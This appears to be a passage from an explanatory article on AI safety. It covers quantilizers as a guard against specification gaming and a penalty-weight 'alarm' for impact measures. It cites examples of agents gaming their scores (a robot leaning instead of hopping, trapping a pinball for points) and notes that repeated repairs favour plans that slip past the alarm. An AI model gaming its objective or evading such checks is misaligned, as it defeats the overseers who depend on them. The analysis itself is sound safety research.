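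Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the score differed from the real objective. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. In another, a pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. The quantilizers learned from the better-scoring demonstrations by people or recorded players.

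On all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the real objective than agents trained to maximize the score. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than an agent that imitated all of them, but quantilizers that used larger fractions did not. On the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory provided a guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that the agents only approximated a true quantilizer and learned from a limited sample.

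Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the part of the objective missing from the score can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. A trusted distribution might then contain great harms that are offset on average by great benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. This problem does not arise for side effects if designers count only harm, because harm cannot be less than zero.

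MIRI acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If useful plans are very rare among the trusted ones, a quantilizer needs a tiny q to find them, and 1/q becomes so large that the guarantee offers little reassurance. The guarantee weakens further if an operator discards useless plans and draws again. If half the draws are useful, redrawing doubles the maximum expected impact of the plan the operator keeps.

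MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total is still at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause. But some harms require a particular sequence of decisions, and a quantilizer that decides step by step can make each step of that sequence up to 1/q times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the whole sequence could become ten billion times as likely, provided it was rare enough originally. Choosing whole plans avoids this, but designers then need a trusted distribution over those plans.

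### Early usefulness as a warning

The penalty weight at which an agent first becomes useful is evidence of whether the measure underestimates its plan's impact. In the example with 10,000 plans, ordinary plans beat doing nothing only at weights of 1 or less, while the harmful plans do so at weights between 50 and 100. Designers who had estimated the limit for ordinary plans could stop and investigate as soon as the agent did anything useful at a weight of, say, 2.

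Mudd and colleagues recommend a related check for statistical models. They simulate data from the model and compare it with the real data. If the real data look extreme, the model may be wrong. Designers lowering a penalty would predict, before they start, the weight at which the first useful plan unlocks. Suppose a typical useful plan has a reward of 0.7 and a measured impact of 100. In the normal model with a thousand plans, the first useful plan then unlocks at a weight of about 0.37. There is only a 1% chance that it unlocks above 1.3, so designers could set the alarm there.

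The alarm would also go off for harmless reasons. In the accurate case, if true impacts varied somewhat more than the designers thought (σ_I of 1.5 instead of 1), some plans really would be that safe, and the alarm would go off more than half the time. If the agent searched a million plans when the designers had assumed a thousand, the alarm would go off almost every time. An alarm set for a weaker agent would therefore go off for a more capable one even if the measure had no blind spot.

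Even a well-set alarm needs interpreting. Suppose it sounds in 1% of cases without a blind spot and in 90% of cases with one.

| Share of agents that have a blind spot to exploit | Chance that an alarm is due to one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

If false alarms are common, operators may start to ignore all alarms. But the effort of investigating one agent's plan is small compared with the harm from deploying a harmful one, so an alarm that is right 8% of the time may still be worthwhile.

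The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. The unlocking weight is no higher in the noisy case than in the accurate case, even though the underestimate is far larger. In the four-plan example, the agent first acted at a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2, and few designers could predict the weight precisely enough to find that difference suspicious.

When the alarm sounds, the operator has to examine the plan, ideally with a reserved measure or in a test environment, and repair the impact measure if it missed something. Each repair and retry also favours plans that don't trigger the alarm, so an agent that passes after five repairs deserves less trust than one that passes at the first attempt.
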